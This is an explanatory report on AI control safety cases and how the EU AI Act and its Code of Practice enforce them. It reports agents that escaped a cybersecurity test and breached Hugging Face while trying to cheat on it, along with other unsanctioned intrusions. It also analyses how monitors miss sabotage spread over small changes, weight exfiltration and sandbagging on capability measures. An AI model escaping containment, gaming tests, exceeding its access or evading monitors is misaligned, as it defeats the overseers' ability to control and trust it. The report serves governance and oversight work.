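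Anthropic also disclosed failures of its own. *Anthropic Risk Report*, by thezvi, lists a case in which unmonitored, unrestricted agents had access to sensitive resources. The company also overlooked a gap for eleven months in the classifiers (automated filters) that cover chemical and biological weapons. Although neither failure shows that a model did anything harmful, both are good reasons to check a premise such as "every route passes through monitoring" against records instead of design documents.

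### What METR's reviews found

In October 2026, METR published its assessment of the August argument, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right and the risk, as of July, was low. But they reached this view mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and gave much less weight to the safeguards or the alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

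So the inability argument persuaded the reviewers, but the other two did not persuade them enough, if at all. That is reassuring about the models of July 2026 but much less so about their successors. The reviewers were also not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. If their doubts are justified, the next report could rate the risk as low even if it is not.

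The review has limits too. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and call their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have redacted any part or vetoed publication, but it redacted nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. Anthropic's feedback was modest given how serious the criticism was, and led to minor changes in wording, some clarifications and an improvement in methodology. After the 2025 pilot, by contrast, Anthropic said it largely agreed with its reviewers, who included METR.

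A review of this kind would not by itself satisfy Appendix 3.5, because the reviewers did not test the model. A right of veto would also be hard to reconcile with the Code's rule that evaluators control the publication of their findings. But the reviewers did consider whether the evidence supports the conclusion, which the Code's evaluators may never have to do.

METR's work on a different risk, that AI could automate research and development, followed a similar pattern. In May, METR (2026) agreed with Anthropic's February rating of "very low" but found that the report didn't contain enough evidence to support it. The survey of how staff used the model was too small and its questions too coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have disagreed with the rating on that evidence alone, but it agreed because of evidence that appeared later, including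 its own tests.

By November, the reviewers had much better access, and METR saw extensive non-public data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that the catastrophic risk was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR was allowed to disclose the redactions and list much of the missing evidence in general terms, but readers still had to take its judgement largely on trust.

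The AI Office is better placed than those readers because it receives Model Reports largely unredacted. It should ask for the kind of argument METR looked for, one that would have reached a different conclusion if the risk had been high.

### Who owns, checks and approves the case

Commitment 8 is meant to stop the people who want to use a model from being the only ones who judge whether it is safe. It divides responsibility for systemic risk into four parts. The Code describes an arrangement that, if a signatory follows all of it, creates a presumption that the division is adequate. Applied to the coding agent, it could look like this:

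| Responsibility | Who holds it | Work on the coding agent's case |
|---|---|---|
| Ownership | Executives who run research or products | Write the case, put the safeguards in place and manage incidents |
| Support and monitoring | An executive who does not run research or products, such as a chief risk officer | Assess the risk and challenge the premises |
| Assurance | A head of internal audit, for example, with outside help where appropriate | Check that the tests took place as described, and tell the board |
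| Oversight | A board committee or another suitable independent body | Question the case and see that the company keeps to it |

The head of research is a sensible owner because they can change how the company uses its agents, but they also gain most from using them sooner. The separate risk executive is there to counter this conflict of interest. Smaller companies may use a simpler arrangement, with one board member responsible for oversight.

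The Code is vague about who gives final approval. A Model Report counts as confirmed once it has the approvals that the company's own governance procedures require. For a safety case that depends on control, a sensible rule would require consent from both the risk executive and the research head, and send any disagreement to the board committee. The 2025 pilot separated authors from reviewers in a simple way. Four people wrote the report, two others reviewed it internally, and METR reviewed it externally.

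The European Commission's study *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (October 2026) examines how companies should interpret Commitment 8. It concentrates on the division of responsibilities, which it finds most in need of clarification. The study interprets the text by its wording, context and purpose, and draws on proportionality and the EU principle that a rule should have practical effect. It also compares the Code with good practice in other safety-critical industries, and turns the results into priorities for companies and a detailed checklist. A study probably carries less weight than formal guidance from the AI Office, but a signatory that ignored the checklist would be wise to have a good explanation.

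The Code also requires signatories to give everyone with a responsibility appropriate staff, money, information and computing power. An auditor without the resources to rerun the planted attempts can check only the paperwork. Signatories must also promote a healthy risk culture. Indicators of this include staff who feel able to challenge decisions, and no retaliation against people who give the authorities information about systemic risks that they reasonably believe to be true. This matters for the coding agent because the first person to learn that a premise of the safety case is false may be a junior engineer reading the monitor's alerts.

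## What control can and cannot guarantee

A safety case that relies on control can at best support a claim such as that a particular model, with particular permissions and safeguards, has at most a 1 in 50,000 chance of causing the listed harms over the next year. The claim doesn't extend to the next model, to an agent with wider access or to a harm that nobody listed. The chance is also never zero. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes an essay in which Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, concedes that people can "never reduce risks to precisely zero" but thinks the right choices can make them very small.

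Small yearly risks add up across companies and years. If ten companies each ran one agent at the earlier limit of a 1 in 10,000 chance of serious harm a year, the chance of at least one such harm within ten years would be about 1%.

The provider must also allow for the possibility that its safety case is wrong. If q is the chance that the argument fails, then

total risk = (1 − q) × risk if the argument holds + q × risk if it fails

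A pessimistic assumption is that if the provider's argument fails, the coding agent's risk returns to 1 in 500, its level without safeguards. A provider that is only 70% confident in its whole argument would then face a total risk of about 1 in 1,600, six times the limit of 1 in 10,000. To stay within the limit, it needs to be about 96% confident. At that level of confidence, a fifth of the remaining risk comes from the safeguard failures that the provider has counted, and the rest comes from mistakes in the argument.

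### Preventing harm and finding it afterwards

The claim a safeguard can support depends on when it acts. *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) uses "control" only for technical and management measures that prevent failures before or during operation. It uses "oversight" for measures that either come afterwards or belong to policy and governance. Oversight finds failures, repairs them, or gives people a reason to avoid repeating them. Some oversight aims to prevent failures, such as when a detector alerts a person to something unusual, but that person still needs a control to stop it.

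By these definitions, several of the measures that make up AI control are oversight:

| Measure for the coding agent | Manheim and Homewood's term | Claim it can support |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on access | Control | The agent cannot do certain things |
| Approval by someone free to refuse | Control | Certain changes will not take effect without review |
| Review of sessions after they end | Oversight | The company will find sabotage and can repair it |
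| Planted attempts before deployment | Oversight | The company knows of certain weaknesses and can fix them |

OpenAI's March 2026 monitor read sessions after they had finished, so it could support a claim that bad code would be removed in time, but not a claim that data would stay inside the company.

Whether supervision counts as oversight or control depends partly on where one draws the boundary of the system. In a factory with human quality control, the inspector provides oversight if the system is the production line alone, but rejecting a faulty product is part of the system's control if the system includes the inspector. Manheim and Homewood, who give this example, leave the choice of boundary to management but want the company to document it, along with what the supervision is for and how it achieves that.

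Putting a person in the loop doesn't guarantee control either. Some systems include a person only as a formality and aren't built to act on that person's judgement. This gives an automated process what Manheim and Homewood call "a veneer of human oversight". An engineer who has ten seconds to approve each of the agent's changes provides only this veneer, whatever the company's procedures require.

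### What a mathematical guarantee would add

The Code's examples of safety mitigations include a technique that provides "high-assurance quantitative safety guarantees" about a model's behaviour (European Commission, *Safety & Security Chapter*). The phrase most naturally means a stated bound on what the model will do, backed by something close to proof. Dalrymple and colleagues used the same phrase in 2024 for a research programme that would combine a mathematical model of the world the AI acts in, a precise specification of which effects are acceptable, and a proof that the AI stays within the specification.

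Such a guarantee could still include a probability, such as a less than one-in-a-million chance of an unacceptable effect. A control test that catches all 300 planted attempts is evidence about attempts like those 300, but a proof covers every case that fits its assumptions, including cases nobody thought to try. A misaligned model also couldn't weaken a proof by holding back, as it can weaken a test. The remaining uncertainty is in the assumptions, because even if the proof is valid, harm can still happen by a route that the world model leaves out.

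Engineers already get strong guarantees for narrow systems. Manheim and Homewood give the example of fuel-injection pump controllers, which work too fast for anyone to supervise. The designers set the limits in advance and build them into the controller, because they know the system and get enough feedback from it. For the coding agent, a provider could realistically aim to prove that its access-control software never grants a permission missing from the approved list, whatever the agent requests. That guarantee would be useful, but it would cover only a small program around the model.

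A proof that the agent will not sabotage the company would need a mathematical definition of sabotage and a model of how software affects the people and machines that use it. Nobody has either in usable form, and making proofs easier to produce would not provide them. Manheim and Homewood conclude that it is impossible to design controls that limit failures if the context changes or the scope of action is unlimited, at least until reliable world models exist. They also cite Mitchell and colleagues, who argue that fully autonomous general systems should never be built.

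For now, this item on the Code's list is mostly a research goal. A provider that relies on it should tell the AI Office which property it has proved, for which component and under which assumptions.

### Where a control claim stops holding

Most control measures depend on overseers who can recognise harm. If the agent becomes much better at programming than its reviewers, they will understand only part of its work. Suppose a reviewer catches 99% of the harmful changes they understand and none of the others. They will miss about 11% of harmful changes if they understand nine in ten, and just over half if they understand half. Tools that help reviewers judge the work more accurately can narrow this gap. The gap also weakens the evidence for the safeguards, because the people and models that design the planted attempts used to test them may be less inventive than the agent.

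Harm is also hard to catch when an agent spreads it over many small actions. Consider a monitor that gives each code change a suspicion score, and an agent whose changes score on average only 0.2 standard deviations above normal. Judging n changes together multiplies that difference by the square root of n, because the random variation partly cancels out:

| Changes judged together | Chance of flagging the agent, with a 0.1% false-alarm rate |
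|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2% |
| 100 | 14% |
| 400 | 82% |

Pooling therefore works, but only after 400 slightly bad changes are in the codebase. The company also has to know what normal work looks like, and it may not if the agent has worked this way since its first day.

Some gradual harm is not visible to any one company. Chin and colleagues summarise an argument by Kulveit and colleagues that the economy, culture and states could each drift away from human preferences as AI takes over more of their work. Ordinary incentives would drive this drift, and people could lose influence without any model breaking a rule, so a monitor that looks for misconduct would not detect the loss.

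Control measures can also miss harms that nobody specified. They need either limits defined beforehand or a person who judges each case as it happens, and few companies can afford to have a person judge every action. Suppose the provider has listed sabotage, theft of weights and tampering with the monitor. The list doesn't cover its engineers gradually losing the ability to maintain their own software without the agent, though that is a serious loss of control in the ordinary sense. The Code requires open-ended testing for unexpected behaviours, which makes surprises less likely but cannot show that a list of harms is complete.

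With irreversible acts, the company cannot learn from its first failure. What it does after catching an attempt also matters. Suppose its safeguards stop 99% of attempts to copy out the weights. If the company shuts the agent down for good at the first attempt it catches, the agent has a 1% chance of ever succeeding, because it has to succeed on its first try. If the company only blocks each attempt and lets the agent keep working, the agent has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts. These figures assume independent attempts, but the difference between the two policies would remain large without that assumption. A provider whose safety case includes irreversible harm should therefore commit in advance to what it will do after catching an attempt.

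A control claim also covers only the copies that the provider runs. If a thief or the model itself takes a copy elsewhere, the provider's figure of 1 in 50,000 does not apply to that copy. The Code's security duties last until the provider publishes the weights or securely deletes them, so it must protect even a retired model until then.

The last limit is that control measures help an organisation keep its model doing what the organisation permits, even when its leaders permit something terrible. Chin and colleagues observe that control is always relative to who holds it, so one group can be in control of a situation while another has lost it. If a chief executive ordered the agent to plant a hidden loyalty in the next model and also decided what the monitor counts as suspicious, no alert would reach anyone able to object. Effective control could even make matters worse, because a well-controlled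 model is a more dependable tool. The remedies are divided authority, protection for staff who refuse, and outside access to the records. These have to bind the people who design the control system.

### The case for control

The main argument for control is that a provider can use it before anyone knows how to verify a model's aims, and learning how may take many years. Even Mowshowitz, who thinks industry standards are far too low, writes that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems in practice, apart from the economic and social effects.

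Control also gives a company time to work on safety. If safeguards let it safely use a model that it otherwise could not, its researchers can study that model and use it for safety research. The benefit depends on what the company does with the time. If it spends a year training two stronger models and learns little about their aims, it ends up worse off, because the same safeguards now have to hold against a more capable model.

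Finally, control can reveal misalignment. The earlier example assumed a 4% chance that the agent was misaligned and a 25% chance that a misaligned agent would attempt serious harm within a year. Suppose the safeguards catch 99% of attempts, and an aligned agent has a 0.1% chance of doing something within the year that looks just as bad after investigation. One confirmed catch then raises the chance that the agent is misaligned from 4% to about 91%, while a year without a catch lowers it only to about 3%. Control is therefore much better at exposing misalignment than at ruling it out. A catch also gives alignment researchers a real case to study, and they have few of these.

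### Objections to relying on control

Critics worry that control gives false assurance. A company with a monitor, an approval procedure and a figure of 1 in 50,000 may take risks it would otherwise refuse, and officials may accept the figure because it looks scientific. Mowshowitz makes a broader version of this complaint, arguing that Anthropic is racing to build superintelligence in order to set an example of good practice, and that this induces other companies to compete on both. He considers even Anthropic's standard of practice "woefully inadequate".

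Defenders of control can reply that companies were deploying agents before control was common, so the realistic alternative is often the same agent with fewer safeguards. This reply is strong for agents already in use but weak for a model that a company would otherwise have held back. The danger is greatest when people leave out the conditions of a safety claim. "The risk is at most 1 in 50,000 if these seven premises hold" is useful, but "the model is under control" mostly isn't. A reassuring conclusion can also owe little to the safeguards. For example, METR thought Anthropic's models were low-risk mainly because their abilities were limited.

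Another objection is that control draws effort away from alignment. Both fields need computing power and researchers who understand frontier models. A company that can operate safely enough without solving alignment also has less reason to solve it. The reply is that much of control is security engineering that a company would need anyway against thieves and careless mistakes, and that the cases it uncovers are useful for alignment research. This addresses the competition for resources better than the weaker incentive to solve alignment. A provider could address the incentive in its Framework, where it already has to estimate when its models will exceed the highest risk tier reached so far. It could state there which questions about the model's aims it intends to have answered by that date, and what it will do if they are still open.

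The ethical objection would apply even if control worked perfectly. If an AI system had interests of its own, confining it, reading its reasoning and shutting it down might wrong it. Chin and colleagues describe an exchange between two philosophers on this point. Nyholm (2022) argues that self-control is usually good but control over others can amount to slavery, so some forms of control over AI might be wrong. Vacek (2023) replies that limited yet considerable control over AI is desirable.

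Nobody knows whether current models have interests, and control measures differ in how much they would harm a model that did. Denying a coding agent access to the payroll database would hardly harm it, but permanently deleting the agent might. A company can usually stop a model and keep its weights in secure storage instead. Uncertainty about a model's interests is therefore a reason to choose the milder of two equally effective measures. It is a much weaker reason to give up control of a system that might cause a catastrophe, since people certainly have interests. Chin and colleagues define control by people's ability to reach their own goals. Under that definition, humanity could in principle avoid this tradeoff by keeping control of what it cares about without directly controlling every AI system.

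The hardest objection to answer is that control will fail against systems much more capable than people. Manheim and Homewood write that it is far from clear whether control of frontier AI can ever be robust. They cite Brcic and Yampolskiy, who argue that it is fundamentally impossible. They also note that many experts think control may require fundamental advances or changes in how developers design AI systems. OpenAI's leaders doubt that even alignment would be enough, writing that with perfectly aligned AI, "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control" (quoted in Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*).

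Defenders of control can accept most of this. They need only claim that control works for models between those too weak to do serious harm and those too strong for their overseers, and that this range is wide enough to be useful. On this view, a provider that relies on control needs a way to recognise the upper limit of the range and stop before reaching it.

### Proposals to limit the gap in ability

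In November 2026, OpenAI's leaders proposed limits of this kind. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested common limits based on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, and other measurements. Companies would commit not to cross a limit until they had reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. On 30 November, chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman took up the idea in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which presents human control as the reason both to keep building AI and to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people.

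According to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026), Altman and Brockman set out two principles for limiting how far AI may exceed people: the limits can loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow, and a company should pass each limit only after showing that it has enough safeguards. The first limit should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. Companies should adopt the same limits because caution puts a company at a disadvantage when it acts alone. OpenAI said its September pause in training and testing came "at a real competitive cost".

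To calculate perplexity, a tester gives a model real text and records the probability it assigned to each next token. The average is

log-perplexity = −(1 ÷ n) × sum of log(probability of each actual next token)

Developers also call this figure the pretraining loss, because they measure it on the raw model that pretraining produces. A lower loss is better. With natural logarithms, a loss of 0.9 means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 2.5 equally likely options.

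OpenAI tested 13 models, going back to GPT-3.5, on text from its own codebase and published the loss for each. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. If ability is outpacing oversight at anything like that rate, safeguards that a company tested in spring may be inadequate by autumn. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) thanked OpenAI for releasing data that help its competitors and called perplexity a good candidate for a measure of intelligence.

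Anthropic replied on 4 December. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) published the company's loss curve and offered to collaborate on shared measures, but saw three drawbacks to basing a limit on loss, which oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) summarises. Loss does not measure what a model gains from reinforcement learning. A company can shift its loss figure through its choice of training data or test format. A limit based on loss would also push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous.

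The figures that oaoage reports from Kaplan's article illustrate the first drawback well. The index in the last column measures a model's overall capability:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

If companies had agreed not to go below a loss of 0.89, the limit would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. Three versions of Claude Sonnet had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140. A common limit also has to be a level of loss, but each company measures loss with its own code, so outsiders can compare the slopes of two companies' curves but not their levels.

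A cap on pretraining would have a mixed effect on control. It might slow the trend towards models that solve problems without writing their reasoning down. But it could create a different monitoring problem if it moved effort to reinforcement learning, which can help a model control what its reasoning contains.

Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, add two concerns. The first is that a company could evade the limit, for example by building a very capable model that never produces the letter Z. It would give zero probability to any text containing a Z, so its perplexity would be infinite and it would pass any limit. Auditors would notice this trick, but they might miss subtler ones or disagree about what counts as a trick. The second is that researchers keep finding better training methods while the limit holds, so a company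 that breaks the agreement, or a thief who steals the methods, could then advance very quickly.

Larsen and colleagues still favour the proposal, provided that a reasonable third party adjudicates. They think gaining time now is worthwhile unless faster progress later outweighs it, and that the companies could amend a flawed standard once it existed. They would like the proposal more if it also limited research into better pretraining methods. They also think it plausible that today's pretrained models are already good enough that further training could turn one into a superhuman AI researcher, in which case a cap on perplexity alone would come too late.

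Kaplan's alternative is to combine several measures, which oaoage lists as a model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. The ability to evade monitoring is the most relevant to control because it tracks the gap that a control argument depends on. It is probably also the easiest for a misaligned model to fake, since the model only has to do badly on purpose. Pretraining loss is harder to fake because developers can calculate it from the raw model's predictions without asking it to attempt anything. A workable limit would probably need both kinds of measure. According to Constantin, OpenAI's post did not say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies respected it, or what would happen to a company that didn't.

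## How regulators check and enforce, in the EU and elsewhere

OpenAI's proposal for common limits did not specify who would check that companies respected them. Under the AI Act, the AI Office is responsible for checking that companies meet their safety duties. Since its enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026, it has mostly used them to ask questions, some about control. Other governments rely more on what companies publish or promise.

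### The AI Office's powers

The Commission holds the powers and exercises them through the AI Office. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), a piece for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, traces them to four articles of the Act. The last column shows how the Office might use each power with the coding agent.

| Power | Article | Possible use |
|---|---|---|
| Request documents and information | 91 | Ask for the monitor's miss rate and a list of the agent's permissions |
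| Evaluate the model and obtain access to it | 92 | Have experts run new planted attempts against the safeguards |
| Require mitigations, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model | 93 | Require approval of security-critical changes, or stop sales of the model in the EU |
| Fine the provider | 101 | Penalise misleading answers or a refusal to comply |

Some of these powers depend on others. Under Article 92, the Commission can evaluate a model if the information it has requested is insufficient, or to investigate a systemic risk. It can appoint independent experts and ask for access to the source code. Under Article 93, it can require mitigations for a systemic risk only after an evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern, so if the AI Office can't carry out a convincing evaluation, it can't order a company to monitor its agents, even if the agents are obviously unmonitored.

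Under Article 93, the Commission can also take a less confrontational approach by first opening a structured dialogue with the provider. If the provider offers to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make that offer binding. OpenAI describes automatic pauses and layered monitoring that go beyond anything named in the Code. A dialogue could turn practices like these into legal duties for one company without any change to the Code.

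The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, and a company can be fined just for refusing an information request, according to Stan (2026) in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. The higher figure applies, so the €15 million matters only to companies with a turnover below €500 million. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* explains that the Commission can send a second request if a company doesn't respond, and that the company risks a fine if it ignores that one too.

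How much a fine deters a company depends on how likely the fine is. Suppose a provider with a turnover of €20 billion could save €100 million by delaying better safeguards. The maximum fine would be €600 million, so the provider gains financially from the delay unless the chance of that fine is more than one in six. Outsiders rarely see what the AI agents a company uses internally do, which keeps the chance low. Better detection would therefore improve control more than raising the maximum fine would.

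Taking a model off the EU market also has limited value against a misaligned internal agent, because the company could keep running the agent in California. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin quoted in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026), considers market restriction one of the Act's strongest tools. But he thinks a provider could avoid the restriction by saying that it has fixed the problem, or that it has shut the model down and now uses another. Pandit wants regulators to clarify which mitigations they could require, possibly including limits on internet access until a company has dealt with its safety problems.

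### What the AI Office has asked

The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, each with the title "Simple request for information". Mätzler writes that providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about Article 55. Virkkunen told Euractiv that the Commission wanted to know how developers of the most advanced models:

- protect the models and their physical infrastructure, so that neither people nor an AI can steal a model;
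- give outside evaluators access and respond to safety recommendations from outside;
- monitor how people use a model after its release.

She did not name the recipients, but said some providers received no request because the Commission was already in close contact with them. A larger group of more than 30 companies received questions about copyright.

The question about theft by an AI follows the Code's treatment of models as possible insider threats. But Virkkunen's account included nothing about how companies monitor agents they use only internally, or who approves those agents' actions. This gap is notable because the summer's incidents had started inside companies.

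In October, Virkkunen spoke publicly about requests to OpenAI and Anthropic. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) linked the requests to agents that had hacked outside organisations. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises that report, the two companies had volunteered documents, but the AI Office found them insufficient. The requests covered security, external evaluation and monitoring of use, so they may have been the August letters or a follow-up to them.

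The Commission's questions in November were closer to control. It asked both companies how many incidents there had been, where the EU was affected, and how they had changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices in response. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are technically harder to monitor (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). A good answer to that question would include measurements, such as the share of misbehaviour that never appears in a model's written reasoning. An official could then check whether the provider's safety case still relies on reading that reasoning.

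For information beyond the companies' answers, the Office has opened a complaint tool for the public, a channel for businesses that build on a provider's model, and a confidential whistleblower tool. The whistleblower tool is probably the most useful for checking control measures, because an engineer on the security team can see something customers can't, which is whether the company's own agents run without a monitor.

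### Thirty-six people

The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when the enforcement powers took effect, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). This is a small team for the job, but testing a monitor doesn't necessarily take many people. Rein and Kaufman's exercise at OpenAI took two people three weeks, or six person-weeks. Running it twice a year at ten companies would take 120 person-weeks, or about three full-time staff.

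However, the unit has to cover weapons, cyberattacks and manipulation as well as loss of control, and someone has to read the Model Reports. Money may limit the unit more than staff numbers do, since METR's investigation of the July incident used roughly $400,000 worth of AI models' time. The Office has appointed a lead scientific adviser to support its testing, but it also needs enough computing power and access to the companies' internal systems.

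Critics want the Office to move faster. Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the Act, told Soares that the Office has the legal powers it needs but lacks the political backing, resources and technical expertise to use them immediately. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, an organisation that works on risks from advanced technology, said information requests were a necessary first step but not enough. By late November, the only publicly known steps were still requests for information.

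In an open letter that Uuk describes, a group of civil society organisations, members of the European Parliament and researchers complain that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. They urge the EU to build the capacity to verify those claims, for instance about computing power and test results. This matters for control because companies know their agents' permissions and failures, and officials mostly do not. The signatories also want the Commission to follow its questions with evaluations, fines and, where necessary, removal from the market.

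In response to calls for new safeguards, a Commission spokesperson said the EU already had "everything in place". This is a roughly fair description of the law. Asking questions before starting an evaluation is also reasonable, and four months is not long for a legal inquiry. But a company can replace a model in that time, and the findings may then describe safeguards that no longer exist. The Office could reduce this problem by asking companies to repeat the same tests on each new model, so that its work on one model remains useful for the next.

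### When a company must report a serious incident

Regulators also learn about failures from the companies that caused them. Article 3(49) of the Act defines a serious incident by its results: death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of rules that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The causal link may be direct or indirect. Commitment 9 of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* sets deadlines for signatories' first reports:

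| Result of the model's involvement | Deadline | Example with the coding agent |
|---|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | A flaw that it planted permanently disables a power station |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days | It copies its weights to an outside server |
| A person's death | 10 days | Its faulty change to hospital software leads to a patient's death |
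| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights rules | 15 days | It destroys a customer's irreplaceable data |

The deadline runs from when the signatory becomes aware of its model's involvement. A reasonable suspicion that the model caused the harm is enough. The shorter deadlines for infrastructure and cybersecurity make sense if the aim is to limit further damage, since a breach can spread before officials receive a report.

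The Code sets a reporting deadline for cybersecurity breaches, but the Act's definition of a serious incident does not mention them. If an agent broke into another company's computers and did little lasting damage, the incident would fall in the Code's five-day category but might not count as "serious harm to property". Under the Code's glossary, the Act's definition prevails where the two conflict, so a company that wanted to report as little as possible could argue that it did not have to report the break-in.

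The first report describes the dates, the harm and its victims, the chain of events, the model and the evidence of its involvement, as well as the signatory's response and any action it recommends to the authorities. The signatory then sends updates at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days of the resolution.

That final report must include a root cause analysis, the most useful part of the report for AI control. The signatory must describe the outputs that led to the incident, the inputs behind them, and any safeguards that failed or were circumvented. An official could compare this with the company's safety case to see which premise was false. If an incident takes six months to resolve, the complete analysis may not arrive for eight months, but signatories must include whatever analysis they have in their updates.

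Signatories also have to start keeping records before anything goes wrong. They recognise in the Code that relevant information is often scattered and may be lost or overwritten before anyone notices an incident. The Code doesn't specify which logs to keep, but for the coding agent a company would need at least records of the agent's sessions, its permissions at the time, the monitor's alerts and how staff responded to them.

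Signatories keep up-to-date descriptions of the model's architecture, the systems it is part of, its evaluations and its safety mitigations. They retain these descriptions for at least ten years after release and must give them to the AI Office on request. They also look for incidents in police reports, the press, social media and research papers, and tell users and business customers how to report problems.

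A near miss, in which a serious incident could have happened but didn't, requires no separate report. If the monitor stopped the coding agent just before it copied its weights, the company could keep this to itself for the time being, although the attempt would be strong evidence about the agent's aims. The company would have to consider the attempt in its risk assessment, and might also have to update its Model Report or mention the attempt later as part of a pattern behind an actual incident. A duty to report the most serious near misses promptly would give the AI Office earlier warning about misaligned models.

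The deadlines start when a company becomes aware of an incident, so a company that monitors its agents poorly gets later deadlines. The duty to look for incidents partly offsets this, as does the Code's assurance that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, by act legal, compares this assurance to the EU's rules on data breaches, under which a notification doesn't automatically lead to sanctions, but adds that nobody yet knows whether the principle will hold in practice.

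### The Hugging Face incident

On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had breached its systems. Five days later, OpenAI disclosed that the agents responsible were its own. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) recounts that the agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and a powerful unreleased model. The breach compromised part of Hugging Face's infrastructure. Stan writes that the agents were trying to cheat on the cybersecurity test they had escaped.

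Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* reports that OpenAI also told the AI Office about the incident, but Benifei complained that the EU had learned of it from a company's blog post. Both accounts could be accurate if the notice arrived after the post, or if the Office did not pass it on.

The incident best fits the Code's category of a serious cybersecurity breach. If OpenAI first suspected its models' involvement on 16 July, its initial report was due by 21 July, the day it made the incident public. An update would then have been due by 18 August if the incident was still unresolved. The actual deadlines depend on when OpenAI became aware of its models' involvement, and on whether the Act applied at all to what happened in the test. GPT-5.6 Sol's role strengthens the case that OpenAI had a duty to report. If only the research model had been involved, OpenAI could more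 easily have argued that it didn't have to report to the Office.

OpenAI did not formally report another incident, in May, in which its agents targeted RubyGems, an online software registry. Independent security researchers made the incident public in September and alleged that the agents had looked for ways to exploit a recently discovered vulnerability. OpenAI said that it could not confirm the allegation, and that its agents had used the site for harmless tasks and to retrieve public information. Euractiv infers that the company may interpret "serious incident" rather narrowly. OpenAI probably didn't need to report the incident if its own account is correct, but it was at least a near miss if the researchers are right.

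In a third case, OpenAI's agents used a German-language website as a makeshift discussion forum. Reports differ on whether the company told regulators. Euractiv wrote on 18 September that it had not, but The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* cites the Commission as saying that it had. OpenAI may have filed late. Outside researchers found the activity, which neither OpenAI's own monitoring nor the AI Office had noticed. That is a bad sign for a reporting system that depends on the company knowing what its agents do.

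Warning signs may also have come earlier. Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), a Chinese legal commentary, cites safety experts who found that OpenAI's team had seen unusual communication by its models during tests in May and had let training continue. If so, a duty to report near misses might have alerted regulators two months before the breach.

Other developers have had incidents like OpenAI's. An Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations, and a Google model accessed the systems of three companies during a cybersecurity test. The UK's AI Security Institute recorded 19 unsanctioned actions against real systems or people in ten evaluation runs, according to *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026). Government testers can evidently lose control of an agent too, so the AI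 Office will need good containment for its own evaluations.

In the United States, the incident led to calls for stronger rules. At an event on these failures held by LawAI, a legal research organisation, and the think tank CSIS, LawAI's Mackenzie Arnold said that voluntary reports had proved insufficient. Arnold wants mandatory reporting, backed by the ability to investigate.

### How rules outside the EU compare

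As of July 2025, only China and the EU had made incident reporting mandatory for general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). California and New York have since passed their own laws. The table compares the main rules' provisions on control.

| Rules | Is loss of control named? | Is internal use covered? | Must companies test safeguards? | Who checks? |
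|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU: AI Act and Code | Yes, in the Code | Disputed if the company never releases the model | Yes, for signatories | AI Office and outside evaluators |
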